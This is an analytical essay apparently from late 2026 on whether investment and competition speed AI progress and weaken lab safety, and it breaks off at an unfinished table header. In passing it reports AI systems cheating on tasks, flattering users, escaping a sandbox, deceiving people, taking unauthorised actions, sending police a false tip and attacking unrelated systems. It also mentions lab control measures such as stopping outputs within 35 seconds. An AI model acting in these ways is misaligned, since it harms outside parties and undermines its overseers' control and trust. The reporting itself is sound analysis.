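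As a check, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share nearly the same algorithms. The horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both, though it levelled off a little among the largest models.

They then used OpenAI's projections of its own spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the period of slower growth.

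Even that scenario assumes that OpenAI's spending keeps rising. A slower case follows from their observation that OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons had grown at nearly the same rate. If spending stayed level and chips improved only at the pace of Moore's law, compute would double every two years, and so would the horizon. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, would take about 7.4 doublings. That would move the milestone from 2029 to about 2040.

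These dates depend on an assumption that the data can't test well, because any two things that grow steadily will look proportional, whether or not one causes the other. The model also leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues show that adding them changes nothing if their number grows as fast as compute, which is plausible when the same investors pay for both. The forecast would change a great deal if AI began doing the research, a possibility they explicitly exclude.

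The horizon has since grown much faster than the old trend. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for the best public models. At that pace, it would reach a month in 2027. The update uses new and harder tasks, so the two trends aren't fully comparable, but the growth rate seems to have nearly doubled. If progress were strictly proportional to compute, the growth rate of compute would have nearly doubled as well.

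### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found in October 2026 that the new computing capacity added each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The group estimated in November that capacity to run AI agents had grown faster, 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. It also reports steady growth on other measures. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by its estimate, and the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

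These are all very fast, but none of them suggests that compute has recently started growing twice as fast. Something else must have contributed to the faster progress.

Reinforcement learning is one possible explanation for the acceleration. A lab that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can raise that share to 30% without increasing the total, but it can't raise the share thirtyfold again. For this reason *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that the horizon's growth of about tenfold a year would slow in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not arrived by November, when the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year. But the acceleration may be narrower than it looks, because Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

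Further growth in compute depends on a few companies and increasingly on outside money. Five cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that these companies' combined capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building at the same rate.

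### Whether cheap followers show that less money is enough

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Nvidia then lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day, as many investors concluded that good AI might need far fewer chips.

The $5.6 million was what it would have cost to rent the chips for one successful training run. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and it also left out salaries. Judging by V3's size and training data, the run used more than 200 times the compute that Gundlach and colleagues took as their 2023 level, so V3 could benefit fully from algorithms whose benefits grow with scale.

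DeepSeek V3's training cost was also closer to the existing trend than it appeared. Sam Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $8 million two years later, even without cheaper chips. V3 appeared a little over two years after OpenAI finished training GPT-4. It was a better model than GPT-4, so DeepSeek's engineers beat the trend, but most of the saving came from training it later.

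DeepSeek also built on research that others had paid for. Google researchers had published the transformer, and OpenAI had shown in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could produce strong reasoning. OpenAI kept the details to itself, but a rival that knows an approach works can skip many of the failures. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models, a shortcut known as distillation. DeepSeek in turn published memory-saving designs and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power, which others have used.

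A follower can reach last year's frontier with much less money, but this doesn't show how fast the frontier would move if everyone had a follower's budget. DeepSeek would have had to spend more on failed experiments without a leader to learn from. Its engineers were good enough that it would probably still have made progress.

Competitors that catch up at low cost also shorten the time in which a leading company can charge extra for having a better model. That could have persuaded investors to spend less, but the big American companies kept increasing their spending after DeepSeek's success.

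### AI that speeds up AI research

The forecasts of delay assume that research needs more compute to go faster. AI agents that write code and run experiments could make the speed of research depend less on compute, because they add research labour without anyone hiring more researchers.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. Scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI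 accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic's models would be improving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

These numbers are less certain than they appear. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The 80% is a judgment that the public has to take on METR's word, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could speed up other developers, which is a sensible concern for a company in a race.

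The finding that Anthropic's training compute grew no faster than before is still a problem for the view that money alone determines the pace of AI progress. But its training compute did keep growing, and the agents themselves run on expensive chips.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, about what a well-paid researcher might earn, though running the models costs OpenAI less than it charges customers. The heaviest users used $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the median had been just over $600 in mid-August. Even if OpenAI calculated the two medians somewhat differently, the cost was rising quickly.

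For this money, the agents finished an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given, measured by how long a person would take, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. OpenAI's researchers also ran a record number of experiments per person in August. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the company had much more compute by then, so it is hard to tell how many of the extra experiments the agents made possible.

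Experiments can cost far more than the agents that run them. In July, METR (2026) set agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In most runs, experiments made up 70–90% of the cost, partly because the agents had constant access to powerful chips and used them wastefully. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. The best agents gave better value than people for the first few thousand dollars of spending, after which people did. Newer models would probably keep their advantage for longer, but making agents cheaper to run helps less when each idea still needs an expensive experiment.

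The main disagreement is over how soon compute will become the bottleneck. Some economists had argued that extra research labour would achieve little without extra compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks Anthropic's twofold speed-up rules out the strongest versions of this view. He still considers a later bottleneck plausible, especially if the best new algorithms appear only at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest. METR saw no bottleneck ahead, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

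Judgment might also be a bottleneck. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If people still have to choose what is worth trying, labs will keep paying for scarce researchers as well as chips.

Investors may therefore have less power to slow AI progress in future than they had in the past. If they had refused to fund the labs in 2020, the models that now help with research would have arrived much later. If they stopped funding the labs today, the labs would still have their chips and agents, and could keep improving their algorithms for as long as they could afford the electricity. If Davidson's later bottleneck is real, that progress would eventually slow.

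### Why anyone pays for the compute

Chips work equally well whether their owner wants profit, military power or scientific prestige. A government that bought as many chips as Microsoft and hired equally good people could expect similar progress, so the estimates of what compute contributes show the effect of spending, whatever the motive. These estimates count against the idea that AGI would arrive at about the same time with or without large investments. A determinist can still reply that someone would have provided the money in any case.

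The technology also helps to explain the spending. Investors can justify larger data centres partly because larger models have been reliably better, which was not true of the AI projects of the 1980s. If the returns to scale had been poor, they would have put their money elsewhere.

The timing of the spending is better evidence of motive. Google published the transformer in 2017 and OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, so the technical opportunity was visible for years. The sixfold growth in new computing capacity came in 2023, after ChatGPT had attracted a huge number of users. Nvidia's much better H100 chip and GPT-4 arrived at about the same time, so it is difficult to attribute the surge to customers alone. But cloud companies, not governments, bought most of the chips, and these companies had customers to rent them to. OpenAI's founders had believed since 2017 that they would need billions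 of dollars of compute, but they got most of it only after they had a popular product.

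## Whether commercial pressure has weakened safety in practice

Investment makes AI improve faster, but a lab could move fast and still be careful. To show that commercial pressure has weakened safety, critics need cases in which a lab lowered its standards and evidence that competition was the reason. They have plenty of cases, but the evidence about motives is less complete. Some labs also held back models and paused training in 2026, which they would not have done if they cared only about staying ahead.

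### Less time for testing

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, and that some had less than a week with its reasoning model o3. The newspaper, which had spoken to eight people familiar with the process, attributed the hurry to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

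OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That is plausible, but automated tests mostly look for dangers that people have already thought of. METR tested o3 for about three weeks and found that it tried to cheat in 1–2% of its task attempts. So testers can find real problems quickly, although METR said that with more time it would probably have got the model to perform better.

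In an earlier case, OpenAI's executives wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference in May 2024, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that September. The *Journal* reported that the safety staff had nine days for their tests, worked twenty-hour days and had no time to double-check the results. A later analysis reportedly found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasiveness. OpenAI told the *Washington Post* that it "didn't cut corners", but admitted that the launch had been stressful. The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, but GPT-4o did come out the day before Google's conference began.

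In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users, sometimes about harmful ideas. A few expert testers had said that the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in small trials seemed to like it. The company withdrew it within days when people complained. No rival's launch explains this mistake, and a company without competitors might also let its customers' approval outweigh its testers' doubts.

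### Models released before their safety documents

Labs usually publish a report, called a system card or model card, on a new model's tests and risks. In 2025 several of these reports came late or not at all.

| Model | Release | Safety document | What the company or its adviser said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | The first release was experimental |
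| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14, 2025 | None | The model was not at the frontier |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

By calling the release experimental, Google was able to offer its best model to the public three weeks before explaining the risks. The late report doesn't prove that the tests were late. It is reasonable to infer that competition caused the delay, but nobody has produced a memo telling staff to skip the documentation because of a rival.

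Labs seem to have become more punctual in publishing reports on their new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3, the day the model came out. But since January 2026 California has required developers to publish such a report by the time they release a new frontier model, and the European Union has its own rules. In May OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit both. If the labs became punctual because the law required it, we can infer little from this about what they would do under competition alone.

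### Safety promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards its most dangerous models need. OpenAI wrote in the new version that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

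The clause explicitly refers to competition. It allows OpenAI to lower a safeguard, but that is not evidence that OpenAI has done so. There is also a sensible argument for the clause, which is that OpenAI protects few people by withholding instructions for a cyberattack if criminals can already get the same instructions from a rival's model.

That argument works for misuse, but not for a model that escapes its developer's control. A rival's reckless experiment does not make OpenAI's less dangerous. The promise to stay more protective than the rival is also weak if several labs adopt it, because each can keep lowering its safeguards to just above those of the least careful lab.

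Anthropic had a similar provision in its Responsible Scaling Policy from 2024, but critics more often cite two other changes it made. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to the model, excluding theft by sophisticated insiders. The timing is the only evidence of commercial pressure in that case.

The second, larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safety measures for them. It kept a narrower commitment to consider delaying development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant, and it promised to publish regular risk reports. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that the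 company was giving in to the market, and said that governments had not acted and that the science of measuring risks had proved harder than expected.

Anthropic's decision is the clearest case of a lab loosening a safety promise because of its rivals, since the company itself gave that reason. But Kaplan's argument doesn't depend on profit, because a charity that thought its rivals would build something worse might drop the promise for the same reason. Anthropic had also raised $30 billion less than two weeks earlier, and a promise that could have stopped it from training new models was awkward for its investors too. Either concern about what rivals would build or the interests of investors would have been enough reason to loosen the promise.

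### What former employees say

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that its "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike had co-led the team responsible for controlling future superhuman AI, and OpenAI disbanded the team after he left. Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and wrote of constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. Sharma did not attribute any particular decision to a competitor or an investor.

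In September, The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) referred to a series of former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who said the companies did not take safety seriously enough. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links such warnings and resignations to OpenAI's new willingness to discuss slowing down.

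People who resign are more likely to be unhappy than people who stay, so their complaints don't show how typical their experience was. The silence of the others is not very informative either, because many of them own shares, and until May 2024 people who criticised OpenAI after leaving could lose shares they had already earned under the company's exit agreements. Leike's complaint is stronger evidence than most, because he ran the team he said lacked resources and had seen how the company allocated computing power.

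### What the labs held back in 2026

In August 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was testing it, and reached outside systems. OpenAI then paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The pause included its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the pause to early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

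*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pause had hurt it competitively. That is probably true, because a lab that stops training falls behind on its next model. But OpenAI kept selling. It released GPT-6 Astra sixteen days after announcing the pause, and by September 11 the model was so popular that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save computing power. OpenAI could easily have put any chips freed by the pause to other uses.

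On September 28 OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It was more persistent than earlier models in finishing its tasks, but also more likely to deceive people and take unauthorised actions. Earlier that month OpenAI had been releasing models "at breakneck speed" (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

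This is good evidence against the strongest version of the critics' claim, that a lab in a race will release whatever it has, but weaker evidence that labs guard against catastrophes. A model that lies to its users and opens their apps without permission is a bad product, and business customers would soon have complained. OpenAI also had the recent GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company with a popular new model can skip a version more easily than one that is losing customers.

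The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, which gave OpenAI an obvious reason to look responsible. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

In November OpenAI said that it trains models without an internet connection and can stop the outputs of its research systems within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had gone further, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called fully rigorous documents an "aspirational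 north star", so OpenAI wants a stricter rule than it can yet meet.

Anthropic made a comparable decision on October 9. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In one case, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension makes it harder to test how AI agents behave online, and online work is a large part of what customers want agents for. Anthropic was also about six weeks from selling shares to the public, and another incident would have been expensive.

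In both August and October, the labs acted after their models had reached other people's systems. Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April is a better example of caution in advance. Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Many customers would have paid for it, and if criminals had used it, their victims would have borne most of the harm.

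### Whether safety sells

Dario Amodei calls his hope for the industry a "race to the top". If one lab adopts a good safety practice, its rivals may have to copy it to keep customers and staff and satisfy regulators. On this view, a safety-minded company does more good by competing at the frontier than by staying out, because rivals don't copy a company that has fallen behind.

There is some evidence that competition can also encourage safety. Anthropic published the first scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its own framework three months later, and Google DeepMind did the same in May 2024. OpenAI also lost a leading researcher, Leike, to Anthropic because of its reputation. In 2025 the two companies tested each other's models for safety problems, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes. Felstead accepts that customers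 or the fear of regulation may make safety profitable, but thinks that fierce competition can still distort how labs weigh its costs and benefits.

Labs copied these policies partly because of competition, but governments were also asking for them. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before a summit in Seoul at which sixteen companies promised to have one. Labs can also copy each other in weakening their commitments. Once Anthropic had dropped its promise to hold back training, a rival that didn't want to make such a promise could cite the most safety-conscious company in the industry as a precedent.

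Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) helps explain when safety is good for business. It separates accidents by whether they hurt customers or outsiders, and by whether they are small and frequent or rare and enormous. A chatbot that gives a customer bad advice causes a small accident that hurts a customer. A model that copies itself to other computers during testing and commits serious crimes would be a catastrophe for outsiders.

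Markets discourage ordinary harms more effectively than catastrophes, and shareholders' limited losses are only part of the reason. A company that stopped its models from inventing facts would win business from banks and hospitals, so every lab works on that problem without being told to. Preventing a rare catastrophe brings no such advantage, because customers can't see that it was prevented. The work also has to begin years in advance, and much of the benefit goes to other people.

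Start-ups have a further reason to neglect rare dangers. Managers of a young company that spends more than it earns worry more about falling behind than about a catastrophe, because the company may not survive a bad year and the catastrophe will probably not happen that year. This argument is weaker for Anthropic now than when Trout made it, because the company has since raised enormous sums. Trout doubts that limited assets explain much of the labs' behaviour, and asks whether Altman or Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

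Trout suggests requiring the labs to buy insurance against catastrophes. An insurer that covered several labs would not care which one won the race, but it would lose money if any of them caused a disaster, so it could insist on minimum precautions. Trout puts the limit of commercial cover at about $20 billion. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not pay for the research.

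The labs' record broadly fits the distinction. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies on their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic got the highest grade, a D, and five companies got an F, according to results reproduced in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). The leading American labs did considerably better on present-day harms. But nobody yet knows what a good plan for controlling superhuman AI would contain, so the low grades may partly reflect the difficulty of the problem.

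The flattering version of GPT-4o is an exception to Trout's account. Flattery was an ordinary fault in an ordinary product, but users in the early trials liked it. Market pressure discourages harms that customers notice and dislike, so it may not prevent harms that are pleasant at first.

### What 272 experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

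One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that a race leads developers or states to release unsafe AI. The experts rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5 on average, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks as the highest. They put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

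The experts also considered a future in which companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions. Their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from competition then fell to about 7%.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if practices stay the same | With practical precautions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
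| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |

The experts seem to think that races are easier to make safe than the other two dangers. Competition started with the lowest rating of the three, so the difference can't be explained by Saeri and colleagues' warning that risks with high ratings have more room to fall. A better reason for caution is that the study did not specify the precautions, so some experts may have imagined a treaty and others a code of conduct.

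These numbers are opinions, and they probably lean towards alarm. Some participants volunteered, and only 20% of those invited through the researchers' database and colleagues' recommendations completed the survey. Specialists also tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than people with good forecasting records do. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competition was not among the five most common choices.

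The study is even less helpful on whether profit is to blame, because its definition of the race covers both companies and states, and both economic and strategic advantage. The definition also describes the race as "increasing the risk" of unsafe releases, so the experts had read that the effect exists before they rated how bad it would be.

### Evidence from biology and nuclear power

Economists have measured how competition affects quality and safety in other fields, where they can compare people under more and less competitive pressure.

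In *Race to the Bottom: Competition and Quality in Science*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins. These scientists deposit their results in a public database that records objective measures of quality, such as how closely a proposed shape fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein used the known features of each protein to predict how much attention its structure would attract. Proteins expected to attract more attention drew more competing teams, and their structures were finished faster but were lower in quality.

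Hill and Stein's results suggest that racing to publish first lowered the quality of research on important proteins. The lower quality might instead have arisen because these proteins are harder to study, so Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map large numbers of proteins, and who had less to gain from publishing first. Difficulty alone should have affected these groups' work on important proteins just as much, but their work suffered less.

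The reward for publishing first was not very large. In a related study, Hill and Stein found that teams whose rivals published first received about 20% fewer citations. A small reward for speed is enough to make biologists rush because, unlike the two AI labs in the earlier example, they face almost no danger from publishing a slightly inaccurate protein structure.

Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) is more reassuring. When many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies whose revenue depended on market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman compared these reactors with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales, using records of events such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation.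 She found that safety improved after the sales, even though the reactors produced more electricity.

The new owners had reason to be careful because a broken reactor earns nothing. A typical large reactor produces about 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. If power sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, the owner loses nearly a million dollars each day the reactor is shut. A regulated utility could more easily pass the cost of an outage on to its customers. The new owners also gained nothing by being first, since a reactor that returned to service a week after a competitor's could still sell its power.

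The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to. The biologists competed to finish first, and readers rewarded them without waiting for a better structure, whereas the reactor owners competed to keep a machine running for decades and quickly lost money if they were careless. Both results also fit Trout's distinction. Hausman measured fairly frequent problems, and there was no meltdown in the data, so the study can't show whether the new owners took enough care to prevent a very rare disaster.

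The wider evidence that Trout reviews is mixed. Airlines with lower profits have had worse safety records, and companies short of money have had more injuries at work, which suggests that financial distress is dangerous. Studies disagree about whether companies with more competitors pollute more.

AI labs compete in both ways. Before a launch they resemble the biologists, because the best new model draws attention and customers, and outsiders can't easily see when a test was rushed. The nine days of testing before Google's conference fit that pattern. After a launch they are more like the reactor owners, because a model that misbehaves every day loses business. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering update within a week.

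The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every American nuclear plant and can order a reactor to shut down. AI labs mostly lack this protection. For example, METR could study Anthropic from the inside in 2026 only because the company let it.

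## What the slowdown proposals of 2026 reveal

Within nine hours on September 12, 2026, the leaders of four rival AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development. If the labs had been racing only because their leaders wanted to, these endorsements should have ended the race. By early December, the labs had agreed on audits and OpenAI had suggested a way to measure a limit, but no shared rule restricted how fast any lab could improve its models.

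### From a petition to a White House accord

On July 28, about 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control it. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI improves without stopping development.

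Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Sam Altman said the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So some of the people setting the pace of AI development were asking for help to make a slowdown possible, but they did not promise to slow down.

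Amodei (2026) called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that set off the events of September 12. His reasons were that AI had been helping to build its successors much faster since about the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet. Although he was a chief executive about to sell shares to the public, he also acknowledged that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make the dangers of AI worse.

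His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Amodei called some of this coordination "legally challenging" and said it would need government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

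Only the second and third steps would limit speed, and Anthropic could take neither by itself.

According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the essay appeared at 10 a.m., and an hour later Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30, and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work. That night David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the essay had been "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Trump rejected a slowdown the following day.

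Altman accepted part of the challenge. He said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators and did not need a new law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But a company can admit evaluators and still train its next model as fast as before.

On September 29 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump at the White House. According to Gan, each company agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism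 and police yourselves." The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres at the event.

### Why audits leave the race alone

In Gan's model of three labs, a lab speeds up because arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a large prize. The accord changes neither the prize nor the odds, so Gan finds that the labs would still devote half of their compute to capability research. Turning the four layers of oversight into law would not change this, because each lab would continue to choose its own speed.

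The audits could still make AI safer. If they made safety research a quarter more productive and the labs didn't speed up, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to 63%. But safer development also makes speed less dangerous, so the labs would raise their capability research from 50% to 61% of compute. That would cancel about a quarter of the improvement, leaving the chance of catastrophe at 66%.

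These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including its assumed racing speed. The assessment of the accord also doesn't account for the time audits take. If a board committee refused to release a model until the auditor had finished, the accord would slow that company a little. But the company could keep training the next model while it waited.

### Two weeks alone, or three months together

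On November 30 Amodei published a sequel. He again described a "race to the top", but this time he also proposed a law. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises its five parts. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block both training and release. Outside evaluators would work inside each company. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, and it could not pass certain levels of capability without matching progress in safety.

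Anthropic began with a weaker version of the waiting period Amodei recommended for the law. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days, rather than 60 to 90, before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents the difference as a sign of investor pressure.

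However, investors showed little sign of wanting Anthropic to hurry. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, Parekh reports, though they could have risen for other reasons, and investors might have disliked a 90-day wait. Amodei proposed a wait of two or three months under a rule that would also bind his American rivals, but two weeks under a rule that binds only Anthropic. Competition between labs explains this gap at least as well as pressure from investors does, because we would expect somebody in a prisoner's dilemma to accept a longer wait if rivals had to wait too. Amodei also said that Anthropic might lengthen its wait, so the two-week figure may partly reflect caution about an experiment.

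If a lab trains a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait means its researchers have to use the previous model about 15% of the time. With a 60-day wait they have to use it about two-thirds of the time, and with a 90-day wait nearly all the time. The proposed law could therefore keep a lab's research almost a full generation behind its best model, while Anthropic's own rule delays research much less.

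The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he now thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85. If the dangerous period lasted six generations of Claude, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

Anthropic gave up more with its other measure. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. The company also moved dozens of technical staff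 from capability teams to safety and security, and was moving over 100 more.

### How to measure a limit

On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggested measuring AI by its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and Amodei credited the company with the idea, according to Parekh. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, and better models score lower.

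Labs could get around a limit on perplexity, though, and would probably do so by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which can make a model a much better agent without making it better at predicting text.

Two rivals cannot keep to a limit on progress that neither can measure, even in an industry without shareholders. Profit makes this problem harder to solve, because each company gains by finding a kind of progress that the measure doesn't capture.

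The measures proposed or adopted since July compare as follows.

| Measure | Does it limit speed? | Whom does it bind? | What would a firm lose by complying alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
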